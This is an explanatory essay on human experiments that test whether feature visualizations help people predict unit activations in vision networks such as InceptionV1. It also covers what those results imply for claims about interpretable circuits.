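# What human studies of feature visualization imply for claims about circuits in vision models

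## Units, feature visualizations, exemplars and circuits

Feature visualization is a technique for finding out what one part of an artificial neural network responds to. A program builds an image from scratch, repeatedly adjusting the pixels until the chosen part responds very strongly, and a person then tries to say what the image depicts. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares the technique with experiments in the 1950s in which Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat, recorded activity in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle.

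Many researchers found the images revealing. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) published one for every channel of a well-known image classifier. Google Research's announcement of the work (2017) described a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used such images as one of several tools to argue that vision networks contain understandable features, and that the connections between these features form "circuits" that people can also understand.

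*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) asked participants to predict which of two photographs would excite a given part of the network. Participants who had seen feature visualizations of that part chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 92% for participants who had seen ordinary photographs that excite it. The researchers had included the ordinary photographs only as a baseline. A follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021), used a different task and again found that feature visualizations had no substantial advantage over photographs.

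That result is a problem for feature visualizations, but it is much less clear that it is a problem for claims about circuits. Working out how far it affects those claims requires defining a few terms.

### The network and its units

Both studies and most of the circuits work use InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition. It is now an old and small model, but interpretability researchers kept using it because so much earlier research had used it.

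InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each a block of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. At each position in the image, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, a step called ReLU. Repeating this across the image produces a new grid of numbers, called a channel, with large values where the image matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to these channels, so later channels can respond to patterns made of simpler patterns. Training adjusts all the weights together until the final layer gives the right category a high score. Nobody decides in advance what each filter should detect, so people have to find out what the filters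 in between respond to after training.

Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules", which run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting channels. Interpretability researchers call these modules mixed3a to mixed5b. In Szegedy and colleagues' design, mixed3a has 256 channels, each a grid of 28 by 28 numbers. A later module, mixed4e, has 832 channels, each 14 by 14. The nine modules have about 5,500 channels in total.

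A unit, in the sense that Zimmermann and colleagues give the word, is one channel, and its activation for an image is the average over all positions in the grid. For an image $x$ and a channel $k$ with height $H$ and width $W$:

$$a_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} A_{ijk}(x)$$

Here $A_{ijk}(x)$ is the number at row $i$ and column $j$. For a unit in mixed4e, the formula averages 196 numbers into one. The average does not show where in the image the response occurred, and a weak response across the whole image can give the same average as a strong response in one corner. Strictly speaking, a neuron is a channel at one position, but writers on circuits often use "neuron" for the whole channel.

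### Making an image that excites a unit

The standard method is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009. It starts from an image of random noise. The program runs the image through the network and records the unit's activation. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the activation would rise if each number in the image increased slightly. For InceptionV1, the gradient has about 150,000 values. The program changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, leaves the network's weights unchanged, and repeats. Training a network uses a similar procedure but changes the weights instead of the images.

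Nguyen and colleagues write the objective as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

and one step of the search as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the step sizes. The search climbs to a local peak and carries no guarantee of finding the highest one.

The term $R(x)$ is the regularizer, a penalty on images that look unnatural. Without it, the activation rises, but the image remains fine-grained static in which a person can recognize nothing. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image that looks like coloured noise but that an older network classified as "bell pepper". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to misclassify them. They say they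 do not fully understand where the patterns come from, but they think part of the cause is that some layers skip positions as they shrink the grid, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Researchers have tried many penalties. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which made images for whole categories rather than for inner units, subtracted $\lambda\lVert x\rVert_2^2$, a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values, to discourage extreme colours. Other methods penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at each step, which suppresses static but also genuine edges. A stronger measure is to train a second network to produce realistic pictures and search only among its outputs. Those images look best but are also the hardest to interpret, because a viewer cannot easily tell which parts come from the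 unit and which from the second network.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied mainly on random transformations to discourage noise. Before each step, their program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Static that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image is moved this way, but an eye or a curve keeps it. They also ran the search on colour-adjusted spatial frequencies instead of raw pixels, which discourages fine noise further, and took 2,560 steps per image. When they wanted several images of one unit, they added a term that favours differences between the images. The two Tübingen studies tested images from this method, so what participants saw depended both on the unit and on human choices about what a picture should look like. Borowski and colleagues raise this as a reason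 to doubt the whole technique.

### Exemplars

A simpler way to see what a unit responds to is to look at its exemplars, the natural images from a dataset that activate it strongly. To find exemplars, Borowski and colleagues ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network, computed each unit's average activation for each photograph, and selected from those with the highest averages. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report exemplars with dog fur and one with a spoon of similar colour and texture, which suggests that the unit responds to a texture rather than to dogs.

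Exemplars need no regularizer because photographs are already natural. But a photograph also contains a lot besides whatever excited the unit, and the case for generating images instead of collecting them starts from this problem.

### Circuits, and units with several meanings

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input (a number computed from the image), and they argue that the features in a network are typically meaningful, in that they respond to something a person can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them, and it is interesting because it carries out a computation that someone can identify. For example, a car detector in layer mixed4c receives input from earlier units that respond to wheels and to windows. Each connection in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights, one for each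 relative position, in which positive weights excite the later unit and negative weights inhibit it. The researchers could therefore see that wheels excite the car unit when they are at the bottom of its field and windows excite it when they are at the top.

Interpreting the circuit requires knowing that its earlier units respond to wheels and windows. Researchers get those labels from feature visualizations and exemplars, so claims about circuits depend on these images.

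Some units are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 of mixed4e, which Olah and colleagues found to respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. A unit that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right is not polysemantic, because those are two views of one thing. Polysemantic units make circuits hard to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations that can't be considered individually.

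Olah and colleagues explain why training would produce such units by proposing superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading them over shared units. Their evidence is that the car detector in mixed4c has no counterpart in the next layer, where the car signal is spread across several units that otherwise respond mainly to dogs. A toy calculation shows how such sharing can work. Suppose two units store three features, each corresponding to a direction in the plane of the two activations, with the directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the next layer can recover the right feature. When two features occur together, the reading for each drops to ½. The arrangement is therefore useful if the features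 seldom occur together, as is the case with cars and dogs' heads.

If superposition is right, the unit is the wrong place to look for meanings and the direction, a weighted combination of units, is a better one. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small additional model that takes a layer's activations $h$ and learns to rewrite them as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i s_i d_i$$

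where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are a long list of directions, usually many more than there are units, and the strengths $s_i$ are nearly all zero for any one image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many directions at once. Applied to the 832 units of mixed4e with a list of several thousand directions, a successful sparse autoencoder might have one direction for cat faces and another for car fronts, with unit 55 contributing to both. Nothing in the training objective mentions meaning, though. That each direction will have just one is a hope, and people have to check it.

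### The forced choice

Both Tübingen studies measure understanding with a forced choice, a procedure from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception. The participant sees reference images that serve as the explanation of a unit, either feature visualizations or exemplars. A control condition has no reference images. The participant also sees two query images and must pick the one that activates the unit more, even when unsure. The query images are two different photographs in the prediction task, and two copies of one photograph with a different patch covered in each in the occlusion task. A participant who guesses will be right half the time on average.

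Experimenters force a choice because people differ in how readily they say yes. If participants saw one photograph and were asked whether it excites the unit, a cautious person and a bold one might know equally much and still answer differently. *Two choices good, four choices better* (Vancleef, Read and colleagues, 2018), a study of depth perception, explains that performance on yes/no tasks depends partly on the person's criterion for reporting a signal, and that forced choice removes that criterion from the estimate. Some bias can remain, such as a habit of picking the image on the left, but the paper cites work that found such bias had a negligible effect on measured thresholds.

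A forced-choice score measures how well people predict a unit's responses with a given set of references, but the score alone doesn't show how they arrived at their answers.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

One possible claim is that feature visualizations help people predict a unit's responses. The relevant comparison is between participants who see the visualizations and those in the control condition, who see no references.

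A stronger claim is that feature visualizations help people more than exemplar photographs do. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gave reasons to expect this. Even if the two help equally, they might contain different information, so feature visualizations could still tell a person something the exemplars don't. Measuring this added information requires showing people both together.

The claim about circuits differs in that it concerns the network, not its viewers. If the car circuit is real, InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheels and windows in the way described. Olah and colleagues point out that this can be tested directly, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. The test doesn't require participants to look at pictures. But researchers had to decide that one unit responds to wheels and another to windows, and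 if feature visualizations misled those researchers, their account of what the weights compute would be wrong.

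## What the human studies found

Most of the measurements come from three studies, and Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel worked on all of them. The studies share their tasks and much of their set-up, so their numbers are easy to compare, but a flaw in the basic design would affect all three.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, the right side of a screen showed nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the left side showed nine that push the unit's activation as far below zero as possible. (Activations can be negative here because the researchers measured them before the ReLU step.) In the middle were two photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one. Participants had to pick the high one, which in practice meant deciding which photograph looked more like the images on the right.

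The participant answered by clicking 1, 2 or 3 next to the chosen photograph, with 3 meaning "very confident". There was no time limit. A green frame then appeared around the correct photograph, so people could learn from their mistakes. The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. The researchers later tested lay people, describing the images on the right to them as the "favorite images" of a computer program.

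Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how much the reference images could help at best, so they made the choice as easy as they could. From 50,000 photographs, they drew the weak query image from the 20 that activated the unit least, and the strong one from those ranked 91st to 110th by highest activation. For the easiest units, the two photographs differed in an obvious way, such as dogs versus humans or round shapes versus angular ones.

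Ten people who already knew about convolutional networks judged 45 units from all nine Inception modules. Each person judged every unit once with feature visualizations, once with exemplars and once with no references, with different query photographs each time. They scored 92% (± 2%) with exemplars, 82% (± 4%) with feature visualizations and close to 50% with no references. The ± stands for two standard errors of the average across participants, roughly a 95% confidence interval.

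Participants made more than twice as many mistakes with feature visualizations as with photographs. They were also less confident, and their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer. Inattention probably doesn't explain the mistakes, because participants missed only 2 of 180 hidden check trials, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image.

The advantage of photographs held across most layers, but not for every unit. For one unit in mixed4d, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with feature visualizations, while nine did with photographs. For one unit in mixed5b, the result was reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few to support firm conclusions about either unit. Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials and found that hard units tended to have very diverse reference images, or references whose common feature didn't match any familiar concept. They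 were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

Before the experiment, participants rated, on a scale from −100 to +100, how well the feature visualizations of three units explained photographs that excite those units. The ratings varied a lot between participants, and the average was about neutral. Some participants said afterwards that the visualizations were exhausting to make sense of. Four said their first gut feeling about them was more reliable than a longer look.

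The feature visualizations used as reference images activated their units about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did, and this difference is hard to remove. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization early, at the point where the activations matched, the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognizable. So the comparison is between artificial images that activated the units very strongly and photographs that activated them strongly, but much less so. The photographs were more useful for predicting responses to other photographs.

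### Experts and lay people, one image and nine

A second experiment tested 10 experts and 13 lay people. Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage for experts. The experts knew about convolutional networks and, in most cases, feature visualization, but they didn't need to have spent months studying the units of one network, as the researchers behind the circuits work had.

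The second experiment also varied how many reference images people saw. Some publications print a single feature visualization per unit, others print several, and a few add images that minimize the activation. The researchers compared one image with nine, and strongly activating images alone with strongly and weakly activating images together, for a total of four arrangements. They used 80 units, none picked by hand.

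Participants shown only one strong image scored 73 ± 4% when it was a photograph and 64 ± 5% when it was a feature visualization. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 65%.) With nine strong and nine weak images, they scored 91 ± 3% with photographs and 72 ± 4% with feature visualizations. They also scored higher with photographs in the two intermediate arrangements.

People shown a single image did nine points better with a photograph than with a feature visualization. This counts against the usual argument for feature visualizations, which is that they leave out the irrelevant contents of a photograph. If that helps people, it should help most when they have only one image to go on.

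Going from one image to eighteen added 18 points for photographs but 8 for feature visualizations. A plausible reason is that nine photographs that all contain fur, on nine different backgrounds, make it fairly clear that the background is irrelevant. The weak images also helped, as several participants in the first experiment said that if they could tell which photograph belonged with those images, they chose the other one.

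The score for feature visualizations fell from 82% in the first experiment to 72% in the second, although both scores are for the same arrangement of nine strong and nine weak images. The score for photographs barely changed. The two experiments used different units and different participants, and it isn't clear which difference explains the drop.

A larger repetition gave an even lower score for feature visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the old task with 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to check that it worked online before trying their new task there. The half who saw only photographs as references scored 84 ± 3%, and the half who saw only feature visualizations scored 65 ± 3%. This version covered only nine units, all from the branch of each module with 3 by 3 filters, and each person did nine main trials.

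People scored higher with photographs than with feature visualizations in all three samples, by 92% to 82%, 91% to 72% and 84% to 65%. The first experiment, which supplies the headline numbers, was the most favourable to feature visualizations, with a ten-point gap about half the size of each of the other two.

### Predicting which part of a photograph matters

The prediction task has a weakness. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a participant can match dog photographs with each other without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Feature visualizations are supposed to be good at showing this distinction. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the occlusion task to test this after reviewers and audiences commented on the first study. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how its response changes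 when part of the image is covered.

In the example from their instructions, the feature visualizations of unit 720 in mixed5a look like birds. Next to them is a photograph of a bird and a dog in the water, followed by two copies of it. A square patch covers the bird in one copy and the dog in the other. The participant has to choose the copy that the machine "favors" more. The right answer is the one with the dog covered, which leaves the bird visible.

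The researchers made this example by hand, and real trials were often harder. For those, they took a photograph that activates the unit very strongly and computed its activation with a patch in every possible position. The patch measured 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image, and had the average colour of the pixels beneath it. They used two copies of the photograph, one with the patch where it reduced the activation most and one with the patch where the activation stayed highest. Such patches could make a photograph so strange that the network responds abnormally, so the researchers compared the network's five most likely categories for each photograph with and without the patch. They reported agreement for 97.8% of the images.

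There were five conditions, with different people in each:

- nine feature visualizations;
- nine exemplars;
- a mixture of five exemplars and four feature visualizations;
- nine exemplars blurred everywhere except in the patch that matters most to the unit;
- no reference images.

Unlike in the prediction task, participants saw no weakly activating references and got feedback only during practice. Each person did 18 main trials, one per unit. The researchers recruited 323 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 50 per condition after applying checks fixed in advance. These checks excluded, for example, anyone who chose the same side every time, or who spent less than 20 seconds on the instructions when there were references to explain.

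With feature visualizations, participants were right 67 ± 4% of the time (again, ± two standard errors) according to the paper's text and 68 ± 4% according to its abstract. With the other three kinds of reference image, they were right 66% to 67% of the time. With no references, they scored 60 ± 3%, since the covered-up photographs give some clues. Accuracy was significantly higher with each of the four kinds of reference image than with none, but the four did not differ significantly from one another.

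Feature visualizations helped people by about seven percentage points, or a little more than one extra correct answer over 18 trials. Photographs helped about as much, although they are supposed to be worse at separating causes from things that merely appear alongside them. Blurring everything in the photographs except the decisive patch made no difference, although this comes close to showing people where to look.

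Low effort among the Mechanical Turk participants can explain at most a small part of the result. The study's two lead authors did every trial themselves in all five conditions, and they did only 1 to 6% better than the participants, even though they had designed the task and saw the same images repeatedly.

Performance varied widely between units. For most of the 18 units, people were at or slightly above chance whichever references they saw, and for one unit in mixed3b they were clearly below chance. A few units were much easier, including one in mixed5a that seems to respond to a combination of yellow and black. The average of 67% could therefore mean that people understood a few units well and most hardly at all. People also tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation, and for some photographs the effects were quite similar.

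Participants also often disagreed with each other. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa was at most 0.40, and people who had seen feature visualizations were relatively inconsistent with one another. The researchers suspect this is because people are more used to photographs and so take more similar information from them.

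*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later test that used the occlusion task to evaluate MACO, a newer way of making feature visualizations. The test had 174 participants and covered three networks, and it compared MACO images with older visualizations and with no visualizations. Both the kind of visualization and the choice of network had a significant effect on the odds of a correct answer. This suggests that results for one method on one network may not hold for others. The test did not compare MACO images with photographs, so it does not show which help more.

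### Larger and newer networks

There were reasons to hope that networks newer than InceptionV1 would be easier to understand. Networks trained on more data make more humanlike decisions, perhaps because they rely on the same image features as humans. Larger networks also have more units, so each unit might represent fewer features.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), tested this with the prediction task on nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Three were versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, that differed mainly in their training. One had the usual training on about a million ImageNet photographs, one was trained on 400 million images, and one was trained to resist adversarial examples. Two other networks were vision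 transformers, which have a different design from convolutional networks.

They chose 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit for each kind of reference image. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. They published the answers as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), so that others could look for ways to predict which units people will understand.

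Making fair feature visualizations for all these networks was difficult because researchers had tuned the standard settings for InceptionV1, and those settings worked badly on other networks. The best settings could differ even between units in the same layer. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore used a program to search for settings for each unit that gave the most varied set of images while still activating the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They found no method they trusted for vision transformers, so they tested the two transformers with photographs only.

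With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of about ten points between two networks, the smallest they thought would matter in practice. The study could have missed a smaller effect of scale, but not a large improvement.

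People did better with photographs than with feature visualizations in all seven networks where they saw both. This is the strongest evidence that the original result was not peculiar to InceptionV1. The ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples is an especially good test, because noisy adversarial patterns are one of the main things that spoil feature visualizations. Other researchers had argued that such networks produce better visualizations, and they were right. People did substantially better with this network's visualizations than with the ordinary ResNet's, but they still did far better with photographs.

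Feature visualizations also seem to leave people less able to tell whether they have understood. High-confidence answers were right more often than low-confidence ones for almost all the networks when people had seen photographs, but for at most two networks when they had seen feature visualizations.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had, if anything, less helpful feature visualizations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no relationship between a network's accuracy and how helpful photographs were. The group later replaced the human participants with an automated score, which let them compare many more networks. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* reports that a network's average score falls as its ImageNet accuracy rises. This fits the impression that newer networks are no easier to interpret, although the automated score only estimates people's answers.

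### Less extreme photographs

All the results so far come from photographs that produce close to a unit's highest or lowest activations. A score of 80 or 90% therefore shows that people can tell these two groups apart, but not that they can predict the unit's response to ordinary photographs, which make up most of a network's input. Feature visualizations might be particularly unhelpful for predicting those responses because, as Borowski and colleagues point out, an image made to maximize an activation may leave out features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum.

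Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the prediction task with less extreme query images on two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on 400 million images. They kept the same reference images, but took the strongly activating query image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and took the weakly activating one from correspondingly far above the bottom.

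People who had photographs as references did markedly worse even at the 99th percentile, and worse again at each further step. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel describe the first step as making the task only slightly harder. That is debatable, because the number of photographs that activate the unit more strongly than the strong query image rises from fewer than 200 in the easy version to about 12,000 at the 99th percentile. But a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others, and someone who understood the unit ought to be able to distinguish it from one at the opposite end.

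For feature visualizations, the researchers ran a harder version only on the ordinary ResNet-50, and accuracy fell close to 50%. The paper is inconsistent about how much harder this version was. According to the text, they did not test feature visualizations in the "hard" condition (the 95th percentile), but the chart shows a result with that label. Either way, feature visualizations were almost useless once the query images came from somewhat further down the range.

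The harder task might be unfair if a unit responds to one kind of thing at the very top of its range and to something else lower down, because the references would then illustrate the wrong thing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth peak that tapers off. However, the 15 units they show are from InceptionV1, which was not in the harder test. A single peak also does not rule out a mixture, since responses to cat faces and to car fronts could overlap without producing two peaks.

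A unit's score in the easy version was only weakly related to how far its score fell in the harder one, and some units that almost everyone had got right became hard to predict. Someone who feels sure of what a unit detects after seeing the images that activate it most strongly may therefore be right about those images but unable to predict how the unit responds to most others.

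## How to read a small gain in accuracy

Whether feature visualizations help people a lot or a little depends on the comparison. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people scored 82% with feature visualizations. That is about 32 points above both chance and the score with no references, but 10 points below the score with exemplars. In the occlusion task, Zimmermann and colleagues measured a score of 67% with feature visualizations. That is 17 points above chance, but only 7 points above the score with no references and about the same as the score with exemplars.

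Counting mistakes makes the difference between the tasks clearer. In 100 trials of the prediction task, a person makes about 50 mistakes with no references, 18 with feature visualizations and 8 with exemplars. In 100 trials of the occlusion task, a person makes about 40 mistakes with no references, 33 with feature visualizations and 33 or 34 with exemplars. So feature visualizations remove almost two thirds of the mistakes in the prediction task and about a sixth in the occlusion task.

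Chance is a misleading baseline for the occlusion task, because people can gain 10 of the 17 points above chance just by looking at the covered-up photographs. "A modest gain" fairly describes the improvement from feature visualizations over no references in that task. In the prediction task, the improvement over no references is larger than that phrase suggests, but feature visualizations give no gain over exemplars.

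### Three other scales

Equal gains in percentage points can also remove different shares of a person's mistakes. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of them, while going from 90% to 100% removes all of them. When Zimmermann and colleagues compared the first study with its online repetition, they found that the gap between photographs and feature visualizations was 2.1 times as large online when measured in accuracy, but only 1.35 times as large when measured in odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones).

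One alternative scale removes lucky guesses. Suppose a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, so that half of the remaining answers are right by luck. Then accuracy is $p = k + (1-k)/2$, which gives

$$k = \frac{p - 0.5}{0.5}$$

At 82% accuracy, $k$ is 0.64. The person knows the answer in 64 trials out of 100, guesses in the other 36, and gets 18 of those guesses right. This calculation treats knowledge as all or nothing, which is crude because people often have a vague sense that one image fits better.

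Sensitivity, written $d'$, allows for vague impressions. Imagine that each query image gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the references, and that these impressions vary randomly from trial to trial. On average, the strongly activating image gives a higher impression, and $d'$ is the size of that advantage in standard deviations. The participant picks whichever image gives the higher impression. The choice depends on the difference between two noisy impressions, and the difference varies more than either of them by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so

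$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(p)$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. The formula assumes that both impressions are equally noisy and that the participant doesn't favour one side of the screen.

The last scale is information. Before a trial, an onlooker who knows nothing about the unit has one bit of uncertainty about which image is right. If the participant is right with probability $p$, hearing the answer leaves the onlooker with an uncertainty of

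$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the answer has therefore supplied $1 - H(p)$ bits. A participant who always guesses supplies nothing, and one who is always right supplies one bit.

| Task and references | Accuracy | Guess-corrected share | $d'$ | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, exemplars | 92% | 0.84 | 1.99 | 0.60 |
| Prediction, feature visualizations | 82% | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.32 |
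| Prediction, no references | about 50% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Occlusion, feature visualizations | 67% | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Occlusion, exemplars | 66–67% | 0.32–0.34 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Occlusion, no references | 60% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

(The occlusion study's abstract gives 68% for feature visualizations, which would be 0.10 bits.)

Accuracy, $d'$ and bits all rise together, so the choice of scale can't change which of two scores is higher, but it can change how large one gap looks relative to another. Measured by accuracy, feature visualizations take people about three quarters of the way from guessing to the score they reach with exemplars. That fraction falls to about two thirds in $d'$ and just over half in bits, so accuracy is the scale that makes feature visualizations look most helpful.

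Performance on the occlusion task looks poor on all of these scales, whichever kind of reference people see. In bits, feature visualizations roughly triple the very small amount of information people get from the query images alone. After hearing one answer from someone with feature visualizations, an onlooker still has more than nine tenths of the original uncertainty.

### What an average can hide

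Suppose people score 75% across all the units of a network, which gives a guess-corrected share of 0.5. They could get this score by half understanding every unit and answering correctly 75% of the time on each, or by understanding half the units perfectly and guessing on the rest.

No unit in the first network is clear, whereas a researcher working with the second can study the clear units and leave the others alone, if they can tell which are which. The information scale shows this difference if it is applied to each unit separately. An answer about any unit in the first network gives 0.19 bits. In the second network, an answer gives one bit for half the units and nothing for the rest, an average of 0.5 bits.

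Telling the two cases apart takes many answers per unit. With ten answers, as in the first experiment, a person with a 75% chance of being right will nearly always get at least five right, but someone who is guessing will also do so more than half the time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected 30, which is enough to separate most units of the two kinds. They found considerable differences between units of the same network. Real networks seem to lie between the two cases, with some units that nearly everyone gets right, some that nobody understands, and many in the middle.

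The same ambiguity exists within a single unit. The occlusion study used ten different photographs for each unit, and scores varied a lot between them. A score of 75% might therefore mean that people vaguely understand the unit, or that half the photographs happened to make the answer obvious. Zimmermann and colleagues had only five answers per photograph in each condition, so some of that variation is probably noise.

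### How much a tie rules out

People in the occlusion task scored 67 ± 4% with feature visualizations, and the lowest score for any other kind of reference was 66 ± 3%. The difference is one point, but each score has its own error. Different people took part in each condition, so the errors are independent and their squares add:

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$$

The difference is thus 1 ± 5 points, so feature visualizations could be anywhere from about 6 points better than the alternative to about 4 points worse. This rules out an advantage large enough to vindicate the technique, such as 10 or 15 points, but not one of a few points. With the abstract's 68%, the difference is 2 ± 5 points and the conclusion is the same.

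A difference of a few points between feature visualizations and exemplars would matter here, because the whole benefit of having references is so small. Feature visualizations improve accuracy by 7 ± 5 points (2 to 12) over no references. The data are compatible with feature visualizations helping twice as much as exemplars in this task, or half as much. It is accurate to say that there is "no evidence of an advantage", but 50 people per condition are too few to show that the two are "equally good".

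The ± figures describe variation between participants, all of whom judged the same 18 units, so they leave out the error from sampling those units from about 5,500. In a pilot for their later study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel worked with a standard deviation of 15 points between units. If units vary as much in the occlusion task, the average over 18 of them has an error of about ± 7 points from sampling units alone. This error affects the comparison between kinds of reference less, because every condition used the same units and most units got similar scores in all five conditions. But the 67% is not a precise estimate for the whole network.

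The prediction task gives much stronger evidence, because the advantage of photographs in both experiments is too large to be explained by chance variation between participants. In the online repetition, participants were right 84 ± 3% of the time with photographs and 65 ± 3% with feature visualizations, a difference of 19 ± 4 points. In the first experiment, the difference was 10 points, with an error of at most about 4 or 5 points, and probably less because the same people saw both kinds of reference.

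### Answering without knowing the unit

A high score shows that a participant understands a unit only if there's no other way to get it. In the occlusion task there are several other ways. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple rules that ignore the unit completely:

- choose the copy whose patch is farther from the centre of the photograph;
- choose the copy whose patch hides less of the main object;
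- choose the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky;
- choose the copy whose patch covers the part that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze.

The rules about the main object and the uniform area did best, each with 63% accuracy. That is better than the 60% people scored with no references, and only 4 points below their score with feature visualizations. So a program that measures how much the covered pixels vary, and uses no information about the unit, does almost as well as a person who has studied nine pictures of what the unit responds to.

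The 63% figure for the main object may be too low. Three of the researchers marked the main object by hand, and in 58 of the 180 trials they couldn't agree or weren't confident, so they replaced those answers with coin flips. The 63% is the average of their three individual scores. When they took a majority vote instead, the rule was right 70 ± 2% of the time, which is higher than the average participant scored with any kind of reference. The average is the fairer comparison, since each participant also worked alone. But the vote shows that the photographs contain enough information to score 70% without any knowledge of the unit.

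These rules work because ImageNet photographs usually show an object and the network is trained to name it, so many units respond to something on or near the object. Someone who uses such a rule has therefore learned something true about the network, but that fact is the same for every unit, so it doesn't help distinguish a unit for beaks from a unit for feathers.

Participants probably used rules of this kind. Their choices agreed best with the rule based on where people look, and least with the rule about the centre. One can estimate how much the references added by changing the formula for guessing, so that people who don't know the answer from the references are right with probability $b$ instead of one half:

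$$k = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

If $b$ is 60%, the score of people who saw no references, participants got the answer from the feature visualizations in about 18% of trials. If $b$ is 63%, the score of the better rules, they did so in about 11%. On either estimate, participants relied mostly on something other than what they learned about the unit from the visualizations.

Zimmermann and colleagues did rule out one other shortcut. Participants could have solved the task by recognizing the ImageNet category if the reference photographs and the query photograph usually shared one, but the overlap in categories was low.

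### Answering by elimination

The query photographs in the prediction task reveal little about the answer on their own, but the weakly activating reference images provide clues. Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that they had used these references to rule out one query photograph, which they could do without working out what the unit responds to. These comments were one reason the researchers ran the second experiment with different arrangements of images.

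Before proposing their own tasks, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can score by elimination. They reused trials from the study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel for two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These replacements show almost nothing about what excites the unit, so people should score 50% if the test measures only their knowledge of what excites it.

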